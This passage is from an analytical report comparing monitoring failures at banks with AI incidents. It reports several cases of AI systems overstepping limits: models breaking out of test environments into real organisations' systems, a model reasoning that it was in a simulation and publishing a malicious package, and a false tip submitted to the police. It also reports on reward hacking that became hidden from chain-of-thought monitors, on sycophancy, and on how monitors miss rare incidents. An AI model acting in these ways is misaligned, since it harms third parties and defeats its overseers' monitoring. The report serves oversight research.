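| Citigroup, mistaken order | 2 May 2022, 08:56 | 08:56, the trader (pop-up) | 09:10 | None | 14 minutes |
| Knight Capital, order router | 1 August 2012 | Before the market opened, staff (emails) | After about 45 minutes of trading | None | Over 45 minutes |
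| Credit Suisse, Archegos | April 2020 or earlier | April 2020, credit-risk staff (limit) | None before the client defaulted in March 2021 | Little or none | 11 months |
| Equifax, credit scores | 17 March 2022 | 22 March 2022, the company | 8 April 2022 | 5 days | 17 days |
| Bank of America, fraud filter | 28 September 2020 | Within about a week, customers | 8 June 2021, under a court order | About a week | 8 months |
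| Wells Fargo, mortgage tool | March 2010 | Late 2013, the bank | April 2018 | Over 3 years | Over 4 years |

In four cases (Starling, Danske, Coinbase and JPMorgan's trade surveillance), noticing the fault took longer than acting on it. All four firms had left something out of a monitoring system, and such gaps trigger no alerts. Acting took longer in eight other cases. The dates for TD and Two Sigma are too vague to show which took longer.

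### Bank of America's automatic refusals

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states on prepaid debit cards. Thieves took tens of millions of dollars from these accounts during the pandemic. When a cardholder reports a withdrawal she didn't make, the law requires the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days. Until September 2020 the bank's staff might compare where the money was withdrawn with where the cardholder lived, or look at footage from the cash machine.

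Claims surged that summer, and the bank had good reason to suspect some were false. California's state auditor put fraudulent benefit claims at nearly $10.4 billion by January 2021. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim matched any of them, the bank refused it without further investigation and froze the account, which cut the cardholder off from benefits.

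One indicator in the filter covered cash-machine withdrawals made with a PIN, according to *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation* (US District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025). A cardholder who disputed a cash withdrawal therefore matched it automatically, so the filter did not separate honest customers from dishonest ones for those claims.

The CFPB found that the bank had used the filter to wrongly refuse about 188,000 customer claims, roughly 740 a day. The bank also ran the filter on old claims that its staff had investigated and paid, and took the money back on more than 11,000 of them. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. In an internal presentation that September, it had acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, which it considered unmanageable at that volume.

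Customers noticed immediately. One woman's card failed on 30 September. By her account, she called the bank at least 15 times over the next six weeks, waiting more than an hour on hold each time. The bank took these claims only by phone, and sent Californians with frozen accounts to the state's benefits agency to prove their identity. The agency had answered and resolved 1% of its calls in August, and the bank had not told it about the filter. Until March 2021, the bank waived the requirement to go through the agency only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

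Two customers got their money back faster by suing. The woman with the tyre sued in November and had her $1,482 back in December. Another customer sued on 26 January 2021, and the bank's letter returning her $1,003 was dated the next day. The bank may have paid to weaken the lawsuits, but its speed suggests that it would have reversed many refusals if it had reviewed them again.

In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself. It kept refusing claims until the injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred it from considering the filter's results for Californian cardholders. On 8 June it stopped relying solely on the filter in all 12 states. The regulators issued their public orders 13 months later. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it $125 million and told it to improve how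 it managed complaints across the company.

The bank did watch for one kind of error, which let suspected fraudsters keep their money. From 4 October to 2 December 2020, the accounts that the filter flagged stayed open by mistake. The bank took roughly two months to discover this, and froze most of the accounts on about 17 December. The wrongful refusals went on for eight months.

Checking a small random sample of refused claims would have exposed the wrongful refusals. Even if only one refused claim in ten was genuine, staff who investigated 50 in the old way each week would have had a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of finding at least one genuine claim in the first week. The bank had too few staff to investigate every claim, but it could surely have investigated 50 a week.

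### Wells Fargo's failed repair

Wells Fargo's customers had much less chance of reporting the bank's mistake, because they didn't know about it. After the 2008 financial crisis, government programmes encouraged lenders to ease the terms of mortgages for people who had fallen behind. Wells Fargo used software to work out who qualified, and one input was the lawyers' fees for the foreclosure.

Borrowers who later sued the bank alleged that the software added the programme's ceiling on these fees to the actual fees, when it should have used the ceiling as a maximum (*Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). If a borrower's fees were $1,500 and the ceiling was $2,500, the software would have entered $4,000. The inflated figure made some qualified borrowers fail the test, and the bank then foreclosed on many of them.

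The error began on 15 March 2010, according to Fortune (2018). The CFPB found that the bank learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that no borrower had lost a modification because of it. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway, and discovered in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. The woman who brought the lawsuit lost her New Jersey home in 2015. Three years later she received a letter explaining the miscalculation, with a cheque for about $15,000.

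The bank could have tested its conclusion in 2013 by rerunning its past refusals with the correct fees. A single refusal that turned into an approval would have proved the conclusion wrong. Rerunning the same cases after the repair would have shown whether the repair worked.

Even after 2018, the bank took years to find everyone it had harmed. WFAE (2018), a public radio station in North Carolina, reported that the number of people known to be harmed had risen within three months because a wider internal review found a second, related error.

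| Date | Wrongly refused | Lost their homes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018, company filing | 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018, company filing | 870 | 545 |
| End of 2020, court case | Not given | 1,246 |
| December 2022, CFPB order | About 3,200 accounts | Not given |

The court's figure combines the 505 borrowers in an October 2020 settlement with 741 more the bank identified shortly afterwards. The CFPB counted every account on which the error led to a wrong outcome, so its total may include cases the earlier counts left out. But the number of lost homes more than doubled between November 2018 and the end of 2020.

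Starling's early figures were also far too low. In August 2022 it told the FCA that 294 customers it had expelled over financial crime had opened new accounts. Its compliance staff had found another 309 forbidden accounts by November and thousands by December, and the total eventually passed 54,000. A firm that finds a fault should treat its first count of cases as a minimum.

The CFPB thanked the public for complaints that helped it detect some of Wells Fargo's many violations, but it did not link those complaints to the mortgage tool. Complaints alone probably could not have exposed the tool's fault. It affected about one account a day at a huge bank, compared with Bank of America's 740 refusals. Refused borrowers also could not see the fee calculation, while Bank of America's cardholders knew whether they had withdrawn the money.

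### How outsiders exposed the London Whale

JPMorgan's traders hid losses by overstating the value of their derivatives, but the other firm in each contract had its own estimate. As a derivative's value changes, the losing side usually hands over cash or securities as collateral. If JPMorgan calculated that it was losing $100 million on a contract and the other firm calculated $130 million, they would dispute the $30 million difference.

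Collateral disputes over the investment office's trades peaked at $690 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That was close to the $660 million of losses the office had hidden, though the two amounts did not have to match. Firms can honestly disagree about the value of a contract that rarely trades, so a single dispute is weak evidence of mispricing. When several firms want more collateral from the same desk, the most likely explanation is that the desk's prices are wrong. In May 2012 the bank told the office to value its positions the way the bank's investment banking arm did, which settled the disputes in the other firms' favour.

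Newspapers and news agencies had already reported the trades in the first week of April, about eleven weeks after the office first breached its VaR limit. The head of the office had ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March, but investors did not know that, and Dimon dismissed the reports as a "tempest in a teapot". The bank disclosed the losses on 10 May.

Neither the trading partners nor the reporters had seen the faulty spreadsheet. The trading partners had their own prices, and their money was at stake. The reporters had sources in a market that the trades had visibly moved. A bank can make better use of such evidence by having someone outside the trading unit revalue a portfolio whenever disputes over its value exceed a set amount.

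### What supervisors received and what they missed

The OCC had examiners responsible for JPMorgan but learned about the size of the trades from the press. The bank was partly to blame. The Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan told the OCC in January 2012 that it planned to shrink the portfolio, which then tripled in size. The bank also stopped sending some of its regular reports on the office's performance.

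But the OCC had enough information to ask questions. It received reports of repeated limit breaches and did not investigate them, and it had not asked about the new VaR model either. Examiners did not ask for the missing reports until the press had reported the trades. A list of expected documents with due dates would have shown within weeks that they were missing.

In 2011 the OCC ordered Wells Fargo to follow the rules of the government's mortgage modification programme, and in 2015 it found that the bank had not complied. According to the Northern District of California court, the OCC found in May 2016 that an error in a loan-decision tool had caused wrong escrow calculations on 76,720 accounts and about 184 wrongful refusals. It fined the bank $70 million and terminated the order that month. The lawyers' fee error continued for almost two more years. Like the first Coinbase error, the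 escrow error was a good reason to test the tool's other calculations by working out a sample of refusals by hand.

The FCA did better at Starling, since it described the narrow screening long before the bank's staff understood it. Several other checks had come close to finding the problem. In November 2018 internal auditors reported significant gaps in the bank's financial-crime controls, and the FCA later worried that the bank had not adequately conveyed them to its board. In 2021 a consultancy pointed out that compliance staff did not check sanctions screening often enough. In February 2022 the FCA wrote to thousands of firms, including Starling, telling them to screen against the latest sanctions list and make sure their systems worked. Starling then delayed its internal audit of sanctions screening until the third quarter of 2023. Nobody involved in these checks seems to have tested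 the system by entering a name from the sanctions list.

Inspectors who examine the models themselves find much more. The European Central Bank's Targeted Review of Internal Models, which ran from 2016 to 2021, covered models that large banks use to calculate their required capital. Inspectors made more than 5,800 findings in 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets rose by about €275 billion, or 12%. At a capital requirement of 10%, the banks would need €27.5 billion more of shareholders' money.

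Supervisors and the banks' own validators had already examined many of these models, so the number of findings suggests that routine checks missed a lot. A finding can concern missing documents or thin data, so not all 5,800 were necessarily wrong calculations, and part of the increase in risk-weighted assets may be a safety margin for uncertainty. Still, if the models' errors had been random, the corrections should have roughly cancelled out. The large net increase suggests that the models tended to understate risk, which lowered the banks' capital requirements. The review took five years and many inspectors, so supervisors could not repeat it every year.

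### Ranking the checks

The table ranks six practices by how well they exposed faults in these cases, with the strongest evidence at the top.

| Practice | What it exposed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent end-to-end test | Starling's setting, two Coinbase errors, the ECB's findings | Little on record, because firms seldom ran one |
| Reconciliation with the source | Little on record, but it would have shown most of the coverage gaps | JPMorgan's missing orders, because staff left those feeds out |
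| Comparison with an outside or second system | TD's gap, the Whale's false prices | Faults that both systems share |
| Customer complaints | Bank of America's refusals, perhaps Equifax's scores | Starling's setting, Wells Fargo's fees |
| Routine dashboards and limits | The Whale, Silicon Valley Bank and Archegos breaches | Starling's, Coinbase's and TD's gaps |
| Scheduled validation | None of the faults in these cases | The Whale's VaR model |

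Reconciliation's place among these practices is based mostly on reasoning about what it would have found, but counting records doesn't require anyone to judge what is suspicious.

Limits and automatic alerts would rank first on speed alone, because they gave an immediate warning at JPMorgan's investment office, Silicon Valley Bank, Citigroup, Knight Capital and Credit Suisse. They rank low because they cover only what someone has thought to measure, and because staff at all five firms had learned to override, reinterpret or ignore them. A bank with good escalation rules could reasonably rank them higher.

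An end-to-end test can also be quick once someone starts it. Starling's review found a fault five and a half years old within a month, so most of the delay was the wait for someone to begin. If a bank runs a test every T months, each run has a chance p of catching the fault, and the runs are independent, then:

average delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

A thorough yearly test that catches 80% of faults takes nine months on average to detect one, while a crude weekly test that catches only 30% takes less than three weeks. Frequent testing can therefore make up for a weak test, but only if each run has a fresh chance of catching what earlier runs missed. JPMorgan's reconciliation skipped the same feeds every quarter, so it could not have found the gap however often staff ran it. Varying the test cases, or the people who choose them, helps to avoid missing the same faults every time.

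### Why the ranking may be wrong

Scheduled validation comes last partly because the public seldom hears about its successes. Suppose banks build 100 faulty models. Validators catch 80 before launch, and routine monitoring catches another 15 within weeks. The last five run for years, until an independent review exposes three and customer complaints expose two. If only those five become public, validation will appear to have caught nothing.

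Validation does find faults, as it did in the British loan-loss models that failed it before the pandemic. Abolishing validation because of the table above would be a serious mistake. The table is better evidence about what banks could add to catch the faults that validators miss.

The source of each case matters too. The CFPB collects complaints from consumers, so it is likely to hear about faults that consumers can see. Trading losses become public through markets and company accounts.

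Hindsight also makes some of the delays before action look less reasonable than they did at the time. After a disaster, investigators search old emails for the earliest correct warning and usually find one, but they don't look for the many warnings about faults that turned out to be harmless. This excuses Wells Fargo in 2013, which at least reviewed the problem, more than it excuses Credit Suisse, whose specialists had confirmed the exposure figure almost two months before Archegos defaulted.

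A bank can get less biased evidence by planting errors in a test copy of its systems without telling the staff who run the checks. It could plant 20 errors, such as a dropped data feed, a wrong date and a shortened sanctions list, then record which check found each one and how many days it took. Because the bank knows about all 20, it can also count the errors that nobody finds.

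## Which of these failures have already occurred in advanced AI systems?

Developers of advanced AI systems have published accounts of real faults that resemble many of the bank failures. Here, an advanced AI system means a general-purpose generative model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, or an agent that uses such a model to take actions through software tools. Most of the accounts concern four American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google and xAI (the chatbot Grok). The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves and chose what to include, so the accounts are more like a bank's post-mortem than a regulator's order.

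### Worse answers that users reported

In August and early September 2025, faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, refers to "reported quality issues", which suggests that users alerted the company. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the log on his blog, gives the dates. One bug affected "a small percentage" of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

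A fault that spoils a small share of answers is hard to detect with an ordinary test. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and a bug garbles 1% of its answers. The bug makes about eight correct answers wrong, so the score falls to 79.2%. But the score typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance between sets of questions, so the developer would probably not notice the drop.

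Anthropic's bugs closely resemble Equifax's wrong credit scores, because both companies supplied a model to many customers at once and had a fault that damaged only part of the output. Claude's users could see when an answer was garbled, whereas a lender can't tell from a score of 630 that it should have been 655. Anthropic also told its customers sooner. Its log described both bugs by 9 September, within five days of the first repair, while Equifax started telling lenders about six weeks after its repair.

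### An update that did well in tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to reinforcement learning, training in which software scores the model's responses and adjusts the model towards those that score higher. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. People often like to be agreed with, and OpenAI believes that adding these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

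The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test was less independent than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn those ratings should earn more of them even if its advice hasn't improved. A lender would make a similar mistake by checking an Equifax score against another company's score built from Equifax's data.

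No bank case closely matches OpenAI's. At JPMorgan, reviewers let traders use a new VaR model before anyone had fixed its known problems. But staff at the bank wanted the model's lower figures to end a limit breach, whereas OpenAI's good results were honest measurements of the wrong thing. OpenAI's case is closer to Citigroup's soft limits, because its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch. OpenAI has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is its testers' judgement.

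Whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers in April depends on how often they had similar doubts. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not publish how many had felt slightly off to someone. If most had, the warning carried little information. OpenAI could learn how well these doubts predict problems by recording each tester's verdict before a launch and comparing it with what happens afterwards, much as a lender tracks its loan officers' overrides.

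OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday staff knew something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. But OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, so its users were in the same position as a bank whose vendor changes a model without telling it.

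### A prompt that someone changed without permission

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, and Grok began to produce responses about the claim of "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder reports that xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement two days later and restored the previous prompt. According to the statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process.

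The Grok incident is very similar to the case of Two Sigma, whose employees could change the settings of live trading models. The main difference is that Grok's users could see the strange responses, whereas Two Sigma's clients had no easy way to know that a trade came from an altered model. xAI also had a review process, which someone bypassed, while Two Sigma left its settings open for years after staff recognised the weakness.

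xAI had a clear warning before the May incident. In February 2025 it blamed an earlier change to Grok's prompt on an employee who used to work at OpenAI. After the May incident it promised extra checks, a 24-hour monitoring team and publication of Grok's prompts. Outsiders can use the published prompts to spot a change only if Grok is using the same ones.

That July, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator John Hickenlooper's office, asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place. A bank that had promised its examiners a repair would normally have to send them evidence of it, whether or not politicians asked.

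### Training that changed the measure

JPMorgan's measured risk fell in January 2012 because the bank had changed the calculation. Google has reported a similar effect in AI training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating. A common form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program.

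In one small training run, Google accidentally penalized reward hacking in the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; main figures quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

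The table shows how this could affect a monitor that reads only the reasoning. It starts with 100 hacks and assumes hacks increased by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The maximum share of hacks the monitor could have caught fell from 89% at the start to 64% by the end. The number of hacks rose by 26%, but the monitor would have reported a 10% fall, and a cruder monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement.

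The 26% rise is an indirect measure, and the run was not part of any model Google released, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. The evidence that the penalty caused the change is stronger, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where scoring had no access to the reasoning.

The mechanism closely resembles JPMorgan's, but the bank's staff wanted a lower risk figure, while nobody at Google was trying to make the reasoning less informative. The training favoured whatever avoided the penalty, and leaving out any mention of a hack avoided it just as well as not hacking. Google could also compare two training runs, whereas JPMorgan could not rerun the first quarter of 2012 with a different model.

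Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to scoring in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning. As at Coinbase Europe, finding one error did not lead Anthropic to find the other in time.

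Redwood Research argues that a person who inspected 100 random samples of what the scoring software received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples contained it, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.92^100 = 99.98%

For the smaller error, the chance would be at most about 1%. A better test for that error is to change only the reasoning and see whether the score changes. Developers can run this test automatically on many samples.

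These accidents may have done only limited damage. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety claims did not depend much on written reasoning at the time. Redwood's chief scientist guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models.

### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also had a problem similar to Citigroup's with its pop-ups. It trains models in thousands of automated exercises, called environments, and uses software to flag those that a model can cheat in. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could check them. Human reviewers also dismissed some valid flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

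In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and had staff test them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairs. This was a stronger response than Citigroup's to its auditors' warning about overrides. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but it has not published how many valid flags its reviewers dismissed.

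To see how much harm such environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed ones. In cybersecurity simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. None of the company's public models that it tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. The experiment concentrated flawed environments that are normally spread among many sound ones, so it shows that they can cause serious misbehaviour, but not how much the dismissed flags contributed to it.

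Anthropic did catch another training problem early. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes in its code to an imaginary "reviewer". They discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

### Tests that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, with the first break-in occurring in April.

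In the tests, Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude took login credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The registry's security software then removed the package. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

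This failure closely resembles the one in JPMorgan's trade surveillance. The bank assumed that its feeds from exchanges were complete, and Anthropic and Irregular assumed that the test environments were sealed. A tester could have disproved the second assumption by trying to open an outside website from inside each environment. However, a bank's monitoring gap does harm only if a customer or trader exploits it, whereas in these tests the model itself did the harm.

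The incidents were also too rare for ordinary sampling to catch reliably. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. A random sample of 1% would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10% a 47% chance.

Anthropic's first count of break-ins was too low, as was Starling's first count of forbidden accounts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

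This is reassuring, but four successes are a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. When Claude is used to check Claude's transcripts, the reviewer may also share a blind spot with the model under review.

A bank's VaR model can be wrong, but it can't reason its way out of a correct result. At Credit Suisse, people explained away the warnings about Archegos, whereas in the software-package case the AI model explained away its own. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, and went ahead.

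### A false tip to the police

Anthropic was also slow to notice a less serious incident. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up eyewitness account through a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam, and that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company disclosed the incident on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

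Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. TD Bank's rules for Zelle had a similar weakness, because they formally covered the product but hardly any of the payments people made with it. The police were also lucky that the tip was vague and nobody investigated it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw, or got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

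Outside testers have had similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Bank validators rarely face this risk because a credit score can't act on its own. The nearest equivalent would be a bank testing its trade surveillance by placing manipulative orders on a live exchange.

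Incidents have also occurred outside formal tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a swarm of agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September 2026.

### What outside reviewers could see

AI developers have no direct equivalent of bank examiners, but some let outsiders inspect their work. The best-known reviewer is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment resembled a supervisor's horizontal review, except that the companies volunteered and METR published its findings.

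METR has also read documents that the public can't, including an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it received for a review (METR, 2026). In October 2026 it published a review of a later risk report, in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

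METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because if the risk is low due to the model's limited capability, the conclusion may not hold for the next model, just as a loan model that works at 3% inflation may fail at 9%. The review also closely parallels the secrecy of bank supervision, since people who read only the public document would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

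Outside review can help even before the reviewer starts reading. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. A bank may likewise find gaps while preparing for an examination.

But METR can't impose a deadline or a fine, and a developer can decline to take part, whereas an American bank can't refuse its examiners. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AISI.

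Some monitoring gaps become known only because a developer reports them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics of Anthropic's August 2026 report. TD Bank had the same kind of coverage gap on a far larger scale, with 92% of transactions unmonitored.

### How quickly a developer can stop

OpenAI has built a fast way to act on a warning, which Credit Suisse lacked. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning.

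The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. At Citigroup, the trader noticed the growing position at 09:07 and managed to cancel the order at 09:10:30. A system like OpenAI's could have stopped the selling by 09:07:35, nearly three minutes sooner, but the algorithm would already have been selling for almost eleven minutes. At Credit Suisse, a faster switch would have made no difference, because for eleven months staff chose not to use the powers they had.

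The pauses are therefore better evidence about escalation than the halt system is. OpenAI gave up eleven days of work on its most valuable models without first requiring proof that the research model had caused serious harm. This is similar to a bank stopping a profitable client's trading on the day of a limit breach. Two pauses in two months also suggest that the first did not solve the whole problem, although OpenAI might reasonably reply that the second shows staff using their power to pause when they need it.

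Anthropic has tried to remove the delay before a person responds to some risks. In August 2026 it described a classifier meant to detect attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. As with a hard block on a trading desk, a false alarm stops legitimate activity, in this case by ending a sound test early.

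### Slow to notice, quick to act

The table gives the two delays from the bank cases, before the first warning and before action, for the AI incidents with usable dates.

| Developer and fault | Fault began | First recorded warning, and who had it | Action | Delay before warning | Delay before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | Before launch, expert testers | 27 April 2025 | None | 3 days after launch |
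| Anthropic, worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | Unknown date, probably users | 4 September 2025 | Unknown | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, internet access in tests | January 2026 or earlier | 23 July 2026, the company | 23 July 2026 | 6 months or more | Less than a day |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026, the company | By 9 October 2026 | 72 days | Up to 11 days |

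In most of the bank cases, acting on the warning took longer than noticing the fault, but in the two most recent AI cases, noticing took longer. Part of the reason is probably that acting put less business at risk. Anthropic could stop its cybersecurity tests without losing a customer, whereas Credit Suisse feared losing Archegos. Developers also usually keep the previous version of a model, so OpenAI could go back to one within a day or so.

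How the cases became public probably explains some of the difference too. Regulators exposed most of the slow responses at banks, often against the bank's wishes. A developer writing its own account is more likely to publish a fault it found and fixed than a warning it left unanswered for four years. The less flattering details, such as the dismissed flags and the repeated exposure of written reasoning, suggest that AI developers are sometimes slow to respond too.

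All of these incidents involved AI developers or their testers, and none involved a bank using a generative model. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so if an examiner finds that a bank's AI agent has failed, the public may not hear of it unless customers complain or the bank publishes its own account.

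## How far can bank-style monitoring be applied to generative and agentic AI?

The Federal Reserve and its two partner agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, the main American guidance on models, as "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote, they leave each bank to work out suitable controls for these systems through its own risk management. The guidance still applies to machine-learning models that neither generate content nor act on their own, such as most credit-scoring models.

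Supervisors do ask about the excluded systems. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination. Examiners ask what technical limits a bank has set, how people review the AI's work and whether the bank can shut it down. The agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not required any particular practice. In a May speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, was still asking which parts of model risk management should apply to AI (Federal Reserve, 2026).

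Banks therefore have to answer questions without knowing which answers will satisfy an examiner. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models, but took a risk by not replacing it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks still have to deal with the risks while they wait for guidance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

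### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework that examiners can use to assess banks' AI. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, including machine-learning credit scores, whereas the term usually means AI far more capable than any person. The framework is still aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 covers the rest.

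The OCC's supervisory framework sets no enforceable requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

The OCC mainly suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow and as an agent acts with less human oversight. An agent's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

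An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the simple agent makes 100,000 payments a month and gets one wrong, which costs $50,000. The advanced model writes 100,000 drafts a month and gets 1,000 wrong, but staff catch 95% of those, and each of the remaining 50 costs $100 to put right. The simple agent makes a thousandth as many errors, yet its errors cost the bank $50,000 a month, compared with $5,000 for the advanced model.

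The example works only if the drafting model can do nothing except draft. A bank can enforce that by not connecting the model to its payment systems. If the bank merely instructs the model not to make payments, sophistication matters a great deal, because a more capable model is better at finding a way around the restriction. During tests, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems. A bank should therefore judge the consequences by what an agent could do with the access it has, including access that nobody meant to give it.

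### What other supervisors cover

Other authorities have mostly kept AI inside their rules on models or written separate guidance for it.

| Authority | Document | Status | Does it cover generative AI? |
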